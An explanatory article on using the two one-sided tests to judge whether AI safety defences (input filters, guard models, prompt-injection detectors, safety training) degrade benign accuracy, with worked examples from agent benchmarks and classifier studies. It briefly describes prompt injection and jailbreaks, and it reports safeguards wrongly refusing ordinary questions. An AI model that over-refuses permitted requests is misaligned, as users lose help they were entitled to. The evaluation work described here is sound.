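# Equivalence testing with two one-sided tests for deciding whether a safety defence degrades model accuracy

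## How a safety defence can change accuracy, and how the change is measured

Equivalence testing is a branch of statistics for showing that two quantities differ by too little to matter. In its standard procedure, the two one-sided tests (TOST), researchers set the largest difference that would not matter, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. Safeguards sometimes make AI models worse at ordinary work, and developers can use equivalence testing to check whether any loss is too small to matter.

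A safety defence is any change to a model, or to the system around it, whose purpose is to reduce harmful behaviour or successful attacks. Attacks include jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get past a model's refusals, and prompt injections, which are commands hidden in an email or web page that the model reads during a task. The common defences are these:

- An input filter checks what goes into the model and blocks or cuts whatever looks dangerous. An output filter does the same to the answer before the user gets it.
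- A guard model is a separate AI model that classifies requests or answers, and can stop them or send them elsewhere.
- A prompt instruction is text that the developer adds to the model's prompt, such as a warning to ignore commands inside documents.
- Safety training changes the model itself, through further training on examples of the behaviour the developer wants.

### How a right answer goes wrong

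A safety defence most obviously lowers accuracy through false alarms, when a filter or guard model flags a harmless question and the user gets a refusal or a weaker model's answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that reroutes requests flagged by a classifier from Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, expecting many false positives, and in August 2026 retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The model kept its name throughout, so an accuracy figure for "Fable 5" on biology questions from June may be a poor guide to the system that users had in August. Safety training can also cause needless refusals by teaching the model itself to decline anything that resembles a dangerous request.

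Other defences let the question through but remove something the model needed to answer it. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested defences for agents that store memories of past conversations. One of them, a reranker, used a model to judge every retrieved memory and drop those that looked untrustworthy. On conversations that contained no attack, it withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A blind audit of 50 sampled drops found only 2 that the memory's content justified. Accuracy hardly changed, probably because many of the dropped memories were irrelevant to the question.

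Missing context can be hard to notice, too. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*, from the University of Illinois, gives an example in which a model translates a product review that contains a planted command. The defended model does not obey the command, but it also omits the sentence containing it from the translation, and the rest reads fluently. An accuracy test detects the omission only if a question depends on the missing sentence.

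Safety training alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its response to every input, so its side effects can extend well beyond dangerous topics. *PromptArmor* (2025) left training-based defences such as SecAlign out of its comparison because they did poorly on agent tasks even without attacks, largely because the training had weakened the models' ability to follow instructions. The best-documented losses come from image classifiers. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 classifiers trained to resist deliberately distorted images with ordinary ones. The average accuracy loss against models of matching architecture was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. About half of those matches were approximate; with exact matches alone, the loss was 4.0 to 14.0 points. It is not safe to assume that language models lose as much, although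 the mechanism is the same.

### A large loss: the AgentDojo detector

In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks for AI agents, such as managing an email account, making bank transfers or booking travel. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on the tasks with and without several defences against prompt injection. With no attack present, adding an injection detector lowered the share of tasks it solved from 69.0% to 41.5%.

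The detector was a small classifier that read the output of every tool the agent used and aborted the run if it flagged anything. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the loss to too many false positives. The design makes their effect worse, because an agent may need many tool calls to finish one task and a single false positive ends the run. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs, independently of one another, a task with ten calls has about a 40% chance of ending early.

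GPT-4o and that classifier are both old by now, but the result has held up on re-examination. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recomputed it from the published logs on 76 of the tasks and found that the detector reduced the share of tasks solved from 67.1% to 42.1%. It also cut the success rate of attacks from 45.7% to 7.9%. The same logs include another defence, a filter that has the model pick the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data. With that filter the agent solved 69.7% of the tasks, two more tasks than with no defence, and the paper calls its utility "unchanged". Whether 76 tasks are enough to support that word is a statistical question, and it applies to most claims that a defence does not reduce accuracy.

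Newer tests have found larger losses. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran a detector from ProtectAI, which also made the AgentDojo classifier, on a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. Without attacks or defences, GPT-4o-mini solved 46.7% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 36.7%. With the detector, both solved 1.7%. Another defence, Progent, had preserved performance on AgentDojo, but with it both models solved less than 7% of the AgentDyn tasks. The loss measured on one set of tasks is therefore a poor predictor of the loss on another.

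Some defences raise accuracy. Repeating the user's request after each tool call raised GPT-4o's score on AgentDojo from 69.0% to 85.5%, presumably because the reminder kept the agent on its task. A measure of the change therefore has to allow for increases as well as decreases.

### Measuring the change

Benign accuracy is the share of ordinary, non-attack test questions that a system answers correctly. Papers on agents call it benign or clean utility, and papers on image classifiers call it clean accuracy. The practice of reporting it next to a defence's success against attacks owes much to Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist for people who test defences. They listed failure to report clean accuracy among the severe flaws of an evaluation, because any loss on ordinary inputs may be too much where attacks are rare and mistakes under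 attack do little harm. For defences that reject suspicious inputs, they also suggested plotting how accuracy falls as the rejection threshold gets stricter.

The defended system's accuracy is only half of what a reader needs. Bunzel complains that papers on robust image classifiers almost never give the accuracy of the ordinary model, so that a reader who sees 84% cannot tell whether the defence cost 2 points or 10. The quantity of interest is the accuracy change, written Δ (delta):

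Δ = accuracy with the defence − accuracy without it

A negative Δ is a loss of accuracy. Δ is measured in percentage points, the unit for a difference between two percentages. The AgentDojo detector's Δ was −27.5 points, a relative fall of about 40%. Confusing percentage points with relative percentages can make the loss look much larger or smaller than it is.

Δ measures the effect of the defence only if nothing else differs between the two runs. In an earlier version of his study, Bhowmik ran the reranker condition and its baseline on different models and reported an accuracy drop of 4.4 points. A new baseline on the matching model showed that the difference in models accounted for 2.9 of those points, and the remaining 1.5 could have been noise.

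The evaluator also has to decide how to score a refusal. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI gave Claude Fable 5 two scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18% when a weaker model answered the questions Fable 5's safeguards had blocked, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. For the successor model, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 22.90% on SRE Bench with fallback models, which helped with 195 of the 262 tasks, and 10.69% with refusals counted as failures.

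Neither gap measures Δ, because both scores in each pair come from the defended system. Fable 5 without its safeguards is Claude Mythos 5, which was not publicly available, so outside testers had no undefended baseline. The gaps show how much the scoring rule can affect measured accuracy. The sensible rule is to score what the user receives, which means grading the fallback answer if the product supplies one and counting a failure if the user gets only a refusal. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing any results.

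### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer puts an input filter in front of a model and runs 2,000 ordinary questions through the system twice, once with the filter and once without. This is a paired comparison, because the developer compares the two results for each question. Each question falls into one of four cells: correct both times, correct only with the filter, correct only without it, or wrong both times.

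| | Right with the defence | Wrong with the defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the defence | 1,530 | 70 | 1,600 |
| Wrong without the defence | 54 | 346 | 400 |
| Total | 1,584 | 416 | 2,000 |

Accuracy is 1,600 out of 2,000 (80.0%) without the defence and 1,584 out of 2,000 (79.2%) with it, so Δ = −0.8 points. The defence lost 70 right answers and gained 54, and Δ measures only the net loss of 16. Exactly one of the two systems is right on 70 + 54 = 124 questions. These are 6.2% of the total, a share called the discordance rate, or churn in some papers.

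The developer cares about more than these 2,000 questions. They are a sample of the ordinary questions that users might ask, and another sample would have given a somewhat different Δ. The standard error says how much Δ typically varies from one sample to the next. To get it, score each question −1 if the defence lost the right answer, +1 if the defence gained it and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is Δ. The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Since −1 and +1 both have a square of 1, the average of the squares is simply the discordance rate. Dividing the variance by the number of questions, n, and taking the square root gives

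standard error of Δ = √((discordance rate − Δ²) / n)

with the discordance rate and Δ written as fractions. In the example this is √((0.062 − 0.008²) / 2,000) = 0.0056, or 0.56 points.

That standard error depends almost entirely on the discordance rate, because the Δ² term is very small. Suppose the defence had lost 270 right answers and gained 254. The two accuracies would still be 80.0% and 79.2%, but the discordance rate would be 26.2% and the standard error 1.14 points, about twice as large. A paper that reports only the two accuracies therefore doesn't give readers enough information to judge the difference between them.

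### The vocabulary of tests

A 95% confidence interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, which here is −1.9 to +0.3 points. If the developer drew many samples of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true Δ. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled, so a biased set of questions or a bad scoring rule can shift the whole interval away from the true Δ.

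A null hypothesis is the claim that a statistical test is designed to reject. In an ordinary difference test, the null hypothesis is that the defence does not change accuracy, so the true Δ is zero. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if the null hypothesis is true. In the example, the observed Δ is 1.44 standard errors below zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.15. Because the calculation assumes that accuracy has not changed, this p-value does not mean there is a 15% chance that the defence is harmless.

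The significance level is the cut-off for the p-value. The tester picks it before looking at the data, and by convention it is 0.05. If the p-value falls below this level, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result significant. A level of 0.05 means accepting a 5% risk of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true.

Power is the probability that a test reaches its positive conclusion when the true effect has a stated size. For a difference test, the positive conclusion is that there is a difference, so a test with 30% power against a loss of 1 point will miss such a loss 70% of the time. The filter's p-value of 0.15 is not significant, but this alone is little evidence that the filter is harmless. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, because its positive conclusion is that the change is small. Whether the filter passes depends on how large a change the developer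 has agreed to ignore.

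## Why a non-significant difference does not show unchanged accuracy

The usual difference test for a paired comparison is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the questions that exactly one of the two systems answers correctly. The filter example has 124 of these, 70 losses and 54 gains. The other 1,876 questions do not affect the result, because a question that both systems get right, or both get wrong, is no evidence about which system is better.

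If the filter makes no difference to accuracy, each of the 124 discordant questions is as likely to be a loss as a gain. The number of losses should then behave like the number of heads in 124 tosses of a fair coin, which averages 62 with a standard deviation of 5.6. The observed 70 is 1.44 standard deviations above the average. McNemar's statistic is the square of that distance, and it has a simple form:

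(losses − gains)² / (losses + gains) = (70 − 54)² / (70 + 54) = 2.06

Under the null hypothesis, a value of 2.06 or more occurs about 15% of the time, so p is about 0.15, as before. Some software first subtracts 1 from the difference between losses and gains, because counts are whole numbers and the approximating curve is smooth. This "continuity correction" raises p to about 0.18. An exact version of the test, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly, also gives about 0.18.

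None of these p-values is below 0.05, so the developer can truthfully write that the filter caused "no significant loss of accuracy". But the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.9 to +0.3 points, so the data are compatible with a loss of almost 2 points. Many readers will nevertheless take the developer's statement to mean that accuracy stayed the same.

### How a small test hides a loss

The problem gets worse with fewer test questions. Suppose a filter lowers accuracy by 3 points, the discordance rate is 6%, and the developer tests the filter on 200 questions. On average, 12 questions will be discordant, with 9 losses and 3 gains. For that split, McNemar's test gives p = 0.08, so even a typical result is not significant. Over many repetitions, the test would fail to detect the loss about six times in ten. The exact version of the test is stricter with so few discordant questions and would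 fail to detect it about seven times in ten.

The table shows how the chance of a non-significant result depends on the number of questions, for McNemar's test without the correction and a discordance rate of 6%.

| Questions | If the defence costs 3 points | If the defence changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77% | 95% |
| 200 | 59% | 95% |
| 500 | 22% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 95% |

A non-significant result is strong evidence against a 3-point loss when the test has 1,000 questions, but weak evidence when it has 200, because a harmless filter then produces that result only 1.6 times as often as a filter that lowers accuracy by 3 points. A reader who sees only "no significant loss" can't tell which case applies.

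This gives developers an incentive to run small evaluations, which make it easier to report "no significant loss". Careless grading also makes it easier, because random grading errors add discordant questions and so widen the standard error. A developer who tests thoroughly is more likely to have to report a "significant loss", even when the loss is tiny. With 200,000 questions and the discordance rate of the filter example, an observed loss of only 0.2 points, which few users would notice, would have a p-value below 0.001.

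This matters even when nobody is cheating, because agent tasks are slow and expensive to run, so agent benchmarks tend to be small. On AgentDojo, the tool filter whose utility was described as "unchanged" solved two more of the 76 tasks than the undefended agent. If the two systems disagreed on 10% of the tasks, the 95% interval for the change would run from about −4.5 to +9.7 percentage points, which is far too wide to show that utility was unchanged.

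Sometimes the p-value comes from the wrong comparison. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested ways of repairing model outputs that had failed a check for responsible behaviour. They report "no significant utility loss (p=0.177)" for self-repair, in which the model revises its own output after feedback. Another model scored utility from 1 to 5. The p-value compares self-repair, which averaged 4.78, with discarding the output and trying again, which averaged 4.74. It does not test for a loss relative to the original outputs, which averaged 4.70. The averages show no sign of a loss, and the natural result to report was an interval for the change from 4.70 to 4.78.

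### The same mistake in medicine

Medical statisticians have criticised this inference for decades. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments. The label implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to find one.

Their main example is a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection treatment. A reported calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it enrolled 100. If the treatments had differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of reaching significance. That is about the rate at which such a test gives a false alarm when there is no difference, so the non-significant result was almost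 no evidence against a difference of that size. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five found a significant effect. The 24 trials combined showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but doctors took a long time to appreciate the value of streptokinase because most of the individual trials were not significant. Researchers testing safety defences could easily miss a harm in the same way. If ten papers each test a type of filter on a few hundred questions and each report no significant loss, the filter may still cause a consistent loss of accuracy that can be detected only when someone combines the results.

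Altman and Bland recommend looking for an estimate of the effect size, not just a p-value. For a defence, this means reporting Δ and its confidence interval.

### Why power computed afterwards does not help

A developer might try to defend a null result by showing that the test had enough power. Whether this works depends on the effect size used in the calculation. A common choice is the effect observed in the study, which gives what statisticians call "observed power". Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found that many authors recommended this kind of calculation for interpreting non-significant results, and called the approach "fundamentally flawed".

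The flaw is that observed power is just the p-value in another form. In the filter example, the observed loss was 1.44 standard errors, and a difference test needs 1.96 to reach significance. If the true loss equalled the observed loss, a repeat of the study would reach significance about 30% of the time. This 30% is the observed power, and it depends only on the 1.44, which also determines the p-value. A result with p = 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%, and one with p = 0.5 always has about 10%. A non-significant result therefore cannot have high observed power, however many questions the developer used.

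Using observed power to judge null results also ranks them in the wrong order. A study with p = 0.06 has an observed power of about 47%, while one with p = 0.5 has about 10%. The first study gives stronger evidence of a change in accuracy, yet a reader who trusts null results from "powerful" studies would find it more reassuring.

Some power calculations made after data collection do not have this defect. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that the timing alone does not make a calculation invalid, and I think this is statistically correct.

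The effect size in a power calculation has to come from outside the data, for example from a decision about the smallest loss that would matter. With 2,000 questions and a discordance rate of 6.2%, the filter test had about 95% power against a loss of 2 points and about 44% against a loss of 1 point. These figures are informative, but they do not depend on the observed Δ, so they are a poor substitute for the confidence interval, which reflects the observed result.

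### A sensitive test for degradation

With enough questions, McNemar's test can detect very small losses in accuracy. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used it to check whether methods for making language models cheaper to run also make them less accurate. Most of these methods were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Checking whether a safety defence reduces accuracy poses the same statistical problem.

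Their version of the test is exact and one-sided. For the discordant questions, it computes the probability of getting at least the observed number of losses if losses and gains were equally likely. Because it tests only for losses, its p-value is half that of the two-sided exact test whenever accuracy has fallen. For the filter example, the p-value is about 0.09, which is still not significant.

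Kübler and colleagues ran the test on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, or 20,282 for the larger Llama model, where they left out a maths benchmark because of a scoring problem. These are four of their results, with the p-value for all questions pooled:

| Model and change | Losses | Gains | Δ (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same command run again | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
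| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | −0.29 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit model (FP8-dynamic) | 346 | 306 | −0.20 | 0.063 |

In the first row, which serves as a baseline, the model was unchanged, yet 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong because small rounding errors can change what a model generates. Other changes that should make no difference in theory, such as running the model on different hardware, switched up to 2.8% of answers. A paired comparison of a defence will therefore include some discordant questions that the defence did not cause.

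The third row is the basis for the paper's claim that the method can detect a 0.3-point drop. The evidence for that drop is moderate because Kübler and colleagues combine the benchmarks in three ways and flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. A strict correction for three tests would lower the threshold to 0.017, which the 0.79-point drop would easily meet but the 0.29-point drop would not.

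The last two rows show why a non-significant result does not establish that accuracy is unchanged. The test flagged a model that lost 0.29 points but not one that lost 0.20 points, although the two models do not differ in any important way. Kübler and colleagues also note that a model that "barely passed might still have some (small) accuracy degradation". The 95% interval for the unflagged model runs from about −0.44 to +0.05 points, and its narrowness is good evidence that any loss on these benchmarks is small. The p-value of 0.063 does not provide that evidence, because a study whose interval extended to −10 points could have the same p-value.

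A smaller evaluation would have missed the accuracy loss from the 8-bit cache on the 8B model. On the three smallest benchmarks, losses and gains were 25 and 25, 23 and 23, and 16 and 20. A developer who had run only these 2,489 questions would have seen a slight improvement. These counts can't establish whether the cache is harmless on those kinds of question, though it may be, since the largest drop was in maths. On the first of the three, GPQA, a loss of 0.79 points would be a net loss of nine or ten questions, and with 50 discordant questions the net result varies by about seven from chance alone.

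To save money, Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing questions whose result is unlikely to change, since only discordant questions count. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and found 5,604 whose score never changed. Dropping these removed almost half of the benchmark but kept between 85% and 90% of the discordant questions in two tests of quantized models. This works well for detecting a loss, but it inflates Δ because the same net loss is divided by fewer questions. A percentage-point figure from a trimmed benchmark is therefore not comparable with one from the full set.

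### *The Price of Safety*: a careful null result

Bhowmik's study is a good example of how to report a null result for safety defences. Besides the reranker, it tested three defences that screen each turn of a conversation before the agent stores anything from it. Sanitization checks for eight text patterns typical of injected commands. Provenance checking blocks text that did not come from the user. Anomaly detection uses a model to judge whether the turn looks suspicious. A final condition combined all four defences.

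The test used five long conversations with 200 core questions, plus 55 questions that the agent should decline because the conversation does not support an answer. Bhowmik ran every condition three times and counted a question as correct if at least two runs got it right. Repeating the runs reduces noise from the model's variability but does not increase the sample beyond 200 core questions.

No defence had a detectable accuracy cost on the core questions, and the 95% intervals had half-widths of 2.4 to 4.6 points. The reranker turned four right answers wrong and six wrong answers right, for a McNemar p-value of 0.75. Its Δ was +0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +3.8. (The raw counts would give +1.0, but Bhowmik gives each conversation equal weight.)

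Sanitization and provenance checking never blocked anything, so any change in accuracy under them was noise. Accuracy rose by 0.7 and 0.8 points overall, and by 6.1 and 9.1 points (two and three questions) in one conversation with 33 core questions. The agent rebuilt its memories for each condition, and they came out slightly different each time.

Anomaly detection and the stacked condition both appeared to raise accuracy by 4.7 points. The interval for anomaly detection, +0.4 to +9.1, excludes zero, but McNemar's test gives p = 0.15. Bhowmik does not count the gain as a benefit. The detector blocked one turn in each of three conversations, which changed the memories the agent extracted. The noise from different memories can be larger than the apparent gain.

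In the earlier version of the study, by contrast, the total loss of 4.4 points just reached significance, with a 95% interval from −9.0 to −0.05. Most of that loss came from the change of model and the rest from the reranker, but neither part differs significantly from zero (the interval is −6.9 to +0.8 for the model swap and −5.0 to +2.0 for the reranker). Treating both parts as zero would imply no total loss, which contradicts the significant overall result.

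Bhowmik interprets the null results as "no effect detectable at this resolution", not as evidence that the defences leave accuracy unchanged. He adds that losses of one or two points would be hard to detect with this design. This interpretation is right, but the reranker's interval allows a somewhat more useful statement.

An equivalence test at the usual 5% level checks whether a 90% interval lies within the bounds. Bhowmik does not report one, but it can be approximated from the 95% interval, whose half-width of 3.2 points implies a standard error of about 1.63. Multiplying that by 1.645 gives the half-width of the 90% interval, which runs from roughly −2.1 to +3.3 points. This fits inside bounds of ±5 points but not ±3, because it includes gains of more than 3 points.

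This is a rough calculation after the fact, and Bhowmik set no bounds in advance. The interval mainly reflects the choice of questions, and five conversations give little basis for generalising to others. Still, "the change is probably within 5 points" is more informative to a developer than "p = 0.75".

### When a non-significant cost turned out to matter

A non-significant degradation can be real and important to users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described filters that Anthropic trained to block jailbreaks seeking information about chemical weapons. An early prototype with a broader remit refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

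The accompanying announcement, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes the increase in refusals as "not statistically significant". The error bars on its chart come from the ordinary formula for a single proportion, which ignores that both systems handled the same conversations. A paired test could have given a very different result. A classifier that only blocks answers cannot turn a refusal into an answer, so if Anthropic scored both systems on the same model responses, all 19 changes were from answers to refusals. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of that would be about 1 in 500,000. If Anthropic generated new responses for each system, some conversations would have changed in each direction and the evidence would be weaker. The announcement does not give the paired counts.

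A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* listed the same 0.38% among the old system's tradeoffs and said that it increased users' frustration. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that refusals and computing overhead had "limited the deployment viability" of the old system. Its successor flagged 0.05% of queries in a trial that ran the classifiers in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

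Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different traffic, different underlying models and classifiers with different scopes. In their own comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.073% for a last-generation system. Measured from that rate, the drop would be about a third.

An increase of 0.38 points means 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. A sample of 5,000 may be too small for an unpaired test to detect that increase, but the extra refusals occur whether or not the test detects it. To decide whether the increase is acceptable, a developer has to specify how large an increase would be too large, then check whether the data rule out an increase of that size.

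## How the two one-sided tests work

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that a defence changes accuracy by at least m percentage points in either direction, and the developer needs evidence to reject it. The developer has to set this margin before seeing any results, based on how large a change would matter to users. A small or noisy evaluation no longer helps the developer, because it rarely provides enough evidence to reject the assumption.

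On 2,000 questions, the input filter in the running example lost 70 right answers and gained 54, so its Δ was −0.8 points. The standard error (SE) was 0.5565 points. Suppose the developer had set the margin at 2 points.

### A test for each bound

A change of 2 points or more could be a loss or a gain, so the null hypothesis has two parts:

- the loss is too large: true Δ ≤ −m
- the gain is too large: true Δ ≥ +m

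TOST tests each part separately. Each test statistic is the distance from one of the bounds to the observed Δ, in standard errors:

loss test: (Δ + m) / SE

gain test: (Δ − m) / SE

In the loss test, a large positive value is evidence that the loss is smaller than m, because the observed Δ is then well above −m. In the gain test, a large negative value is evidence that the gain is smaller than m. The cut-offs at the 5% level are +1.645 and −1.645, because a normally distributed quantity is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, and more than 1.645 below it another 5%.

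For the filter, the loss test gives (−0.8 + 2) / 0.5565 = 2.16, with a p-value of about 0.016. The gain test gives (−0.8 − 2) / 0.5565 = −5.03, with a p-value below one in a million. The developer can reject both null hypotheses and so declare that accuracy with and without the filter is equivalent within ±2 points.

The p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two, here 0.016, because equivalence requires both to be below 0.05. The larger p-value always comes from the bound nearer to the observed Δ. The filter lowered accuracy in the sample, so the equivalence result depends on the loss test.

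With a margin of 1 point, the statistics are 0.36 and −3.23, and the p-values are 0.36 and 0.0006. The loss test fails, so the developer can't declare equivalence within ±1 point. This doesn't show that the filter lowers accuracy by a point or more, and the observed loss was smaller than that. A developer who concluded from p = 0.36 that the systems are "not equivalent" would be treating a failure to reject a hypothesis as evidence that it is true. Reading a non-significant difference as "no loss" is the same mistake.

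### Why two tests at 5% need no correction

Running several tests often increases the risk of a false positive. In the quantization study by Kübler and colleagues, any one of three p-values could flag a model, so the false-alarm rate could reach 15%. TOST avoids this problem because the developer has to pass both tests.

Suppose the filter lowers accuracy by 2 points or more. The null hypothesis of the loss test is then true, and the test wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. Declaring equivalence would require that error, so the risk of a false declaration is also at most 5%. Also requiring the gain test to pass can only reduce that risk. If the filter instead raises accuracy by 2 points or more, the same argument applies to the gain test. The declaration can be false only in these two cases, and the true Δ cannot lie beyond both bounds at once.

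Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and Roger Berger and Jason Hsu set out the theory for drug trials in 1996. The null hypothesis is a union (the loss is too large or the gain is too large), and the developer rejects it only when the result falls in the intersection of the two tests' rejection regions. A union-intersection test is the opposite design, in which a single rejection is enough. Berger contrasts the two in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), noting that running each part of a union-intersection test at 5% pushes the overall error rate above 5%, so each part needs a stricter level.

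The 5% is a worst case that applies when the true loss is exactly 2 points. If the true loss were 3 points, the filter would pass a 2,000-question test with bounds of ±2 points only about once in 3,000 attempts.

A developer who wants to claim equivalence on every one of six benchmarks can likewise test each at 5% without a correction, because every test has to pass. But if each test has an 80% chance of passing, independently of the others, all six will pass only 26% of the time. A developer who instead runs six tests and reports only the ones that pass does need a correction, because each extra test adds another chance of falsely declaring equivalence.

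### Why the matching interval is 90%

The loss test passes when the observed Δ is more than 1.645 standard errors above −m, and the gain test passes when it is more than 1.645 standard errors below +m. Rearranging gives:

Δ − 1.645 × SE > −m

Δ + 1.645 × SE < +m

The left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval, so a defence passes TOST at the 5% level exactly when that whole interval lies inside the bounds. For the filter, the interval is −0.8 ± 0.92, or −1.72 to +0.12. This fits inside ±2 but not ±1, and the filter would pass with any margin above 1.72 points.

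Using a 90% interval gives a 5% risk of falsely declaring equivalence, although it may look less strict than the usual 95% interval. The interval leaves 5% outside each end, and only one end can cause a false declaration. Requiring a 95% interval to fall inside the bounds means testing at the 2.5% level.

The interval also shows when an evaluation is too small. With 200 questions and a discordance rate of 6%, a 90% interval extends about 2.8 points on either side of the estimate. No result could then establish equivalence within ±2 points, even if losses and gains were equal. This is an extreme case of a weakness that Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997) described in *An unbiased test for the bioequivalence problem*. They showed that TOST is "biased", which in statistics means that it is sometimes less likely to pass two treatments that are equivalent than two that differ by exactly the margin.

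Brown and his co-authors constructed tests with the same 5% error rate as TOST and more power, sometimes noticeably more. But TOST passes every result whose 90% interval fits inside the bounds, so any additional results that another test passes must have intervals that extend beyond them. A developer would have trouble defending such a result to a sceptical reader, and the extra power matters least when an evaluation has many questions.

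### Origins in drug testing

TOST comes from the testing of generic drugs. A manufacturer has to show that its version delivers about as much of the active substance to the bloodstream as the original. In 1987 Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), compared TOST with an older rule called the power approach. That rule let a manufacturer claim equivalence if a difference test was not significant and the study had at least 80% power to detect a 20% difference.

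The power approach at least requires an effect size from outside the data, but greater precision can count against the manufacturer. A very precise study may find a significant difference of 1% and fail a good generic. With TOST, extra precision helps any product whose true difference is inside the bounds. TOST is now the standard method, and the FDA accepts a generic if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of average exposures lies between 80% and 125%.

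Psychologists took up the method much later. In 2017, Daniël Lakens published a practical primer, with a spreadsheet and free software, for researchers who wanted to show that an effect was too small to matter. Psychologists usually set the bounds at the "smallest effect size of interest", which for a safety defence would be the smallest change in accuracy that matters.

### Combining it with a difference test

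A difference test and an equivalence test have different null hypotheses, so a developer can run both on the same data. All four combinations of results are possible. The table gives an invented example of each, using equivalence bounds of ±2 points and McNemar's test without the continuity correction as the difference test.

| Questions | Losses, gains | Δ | 90% interval | Difference test p | TOST p | Result |
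|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 70, 54 | −0.8 | −1.72 to +0.12 | 0.15 | 0.016 | Equivalent, no difference shown |
| 20,000 | 700, 540 | −0.8 | −1.09 to −0.51 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | Different, yet equivalent |
| 200 | 7, 5 | −1.0 | −3.85 to +1.85 | 0.56 | 0.28 | Neither shown |
| 2,000 | 130, 50 | −4.0 | −5.09 to −2.91 | < 0.001 | > 0.99 | Different, equivalence not shown |

A result is "different, yet equivalent" when the change is real but smaller than the margin. With 20,000 questions, the developer knows that the filter lowers accuracy by between half a point and 1.1 points. Reporting only that the filter passed an equivalence test would be misleading, because the same data are strong evidence of a loss. Even this many questions would not establish equivalence within ±1 point, because the interval extends just past −1. The 8-bit cache that Kübler and colleagues tested on the smaller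 Llama model gave almost the same result, with a 90% interval of −1.10 to −0.48 points.

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on logic puzzles in English and Korean. For eight types of puzzle, the two versions differ only in language. Choi and her co-authors set equivalence bounds of ±10 points in advance and ran TOST on 12 models. All 12 passed, with gaps between −2.7 and +5.0 points. Three of the puzzle types used the same puzzles in both languages, which allowed paired comparisons. Paired TOST again supported equivalence, while McNemar's test found significant differences of at most 4.8 points for four models. With 12 models, chance alone would produce fewer than one significant difference on average.

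Choi and colleagues write that equivalence within ±10 points "does not imply equal accuracy across languages". Their largest gap, for example, was for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which solved 49.5% of the puzzles in English and 44.5% in Korean. If the two sets of 2,400 puzzles are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the difference is roughly +2.6 to +7.4 points. The model is very probably worse in Korean, and it would fail an equivalence test with bounds of ±5.

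They also applied the Holm correction, which makes the individual tests stricter to account for running 12 of them. Separate claims about individual models require this correction, but the claim that all 12 models are equivalent does not, by the intersection-union argument.

Other researchers draw stronger conclusions from the same pattern. In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Resemble AI, tested the company's detector of AI-generated speech. They compared its accuracy between groups of speakers, using bounds of ±2 points and 99% intervals. Accuracy was 98.7% for speakers from east of the Mississippi and 97.7% for those from the west, and the interval for the difference was +0.3 to +1.7. Accuracy was 97.9% for men and 98.7% for women, with an interval of −1.4 to −0.1.

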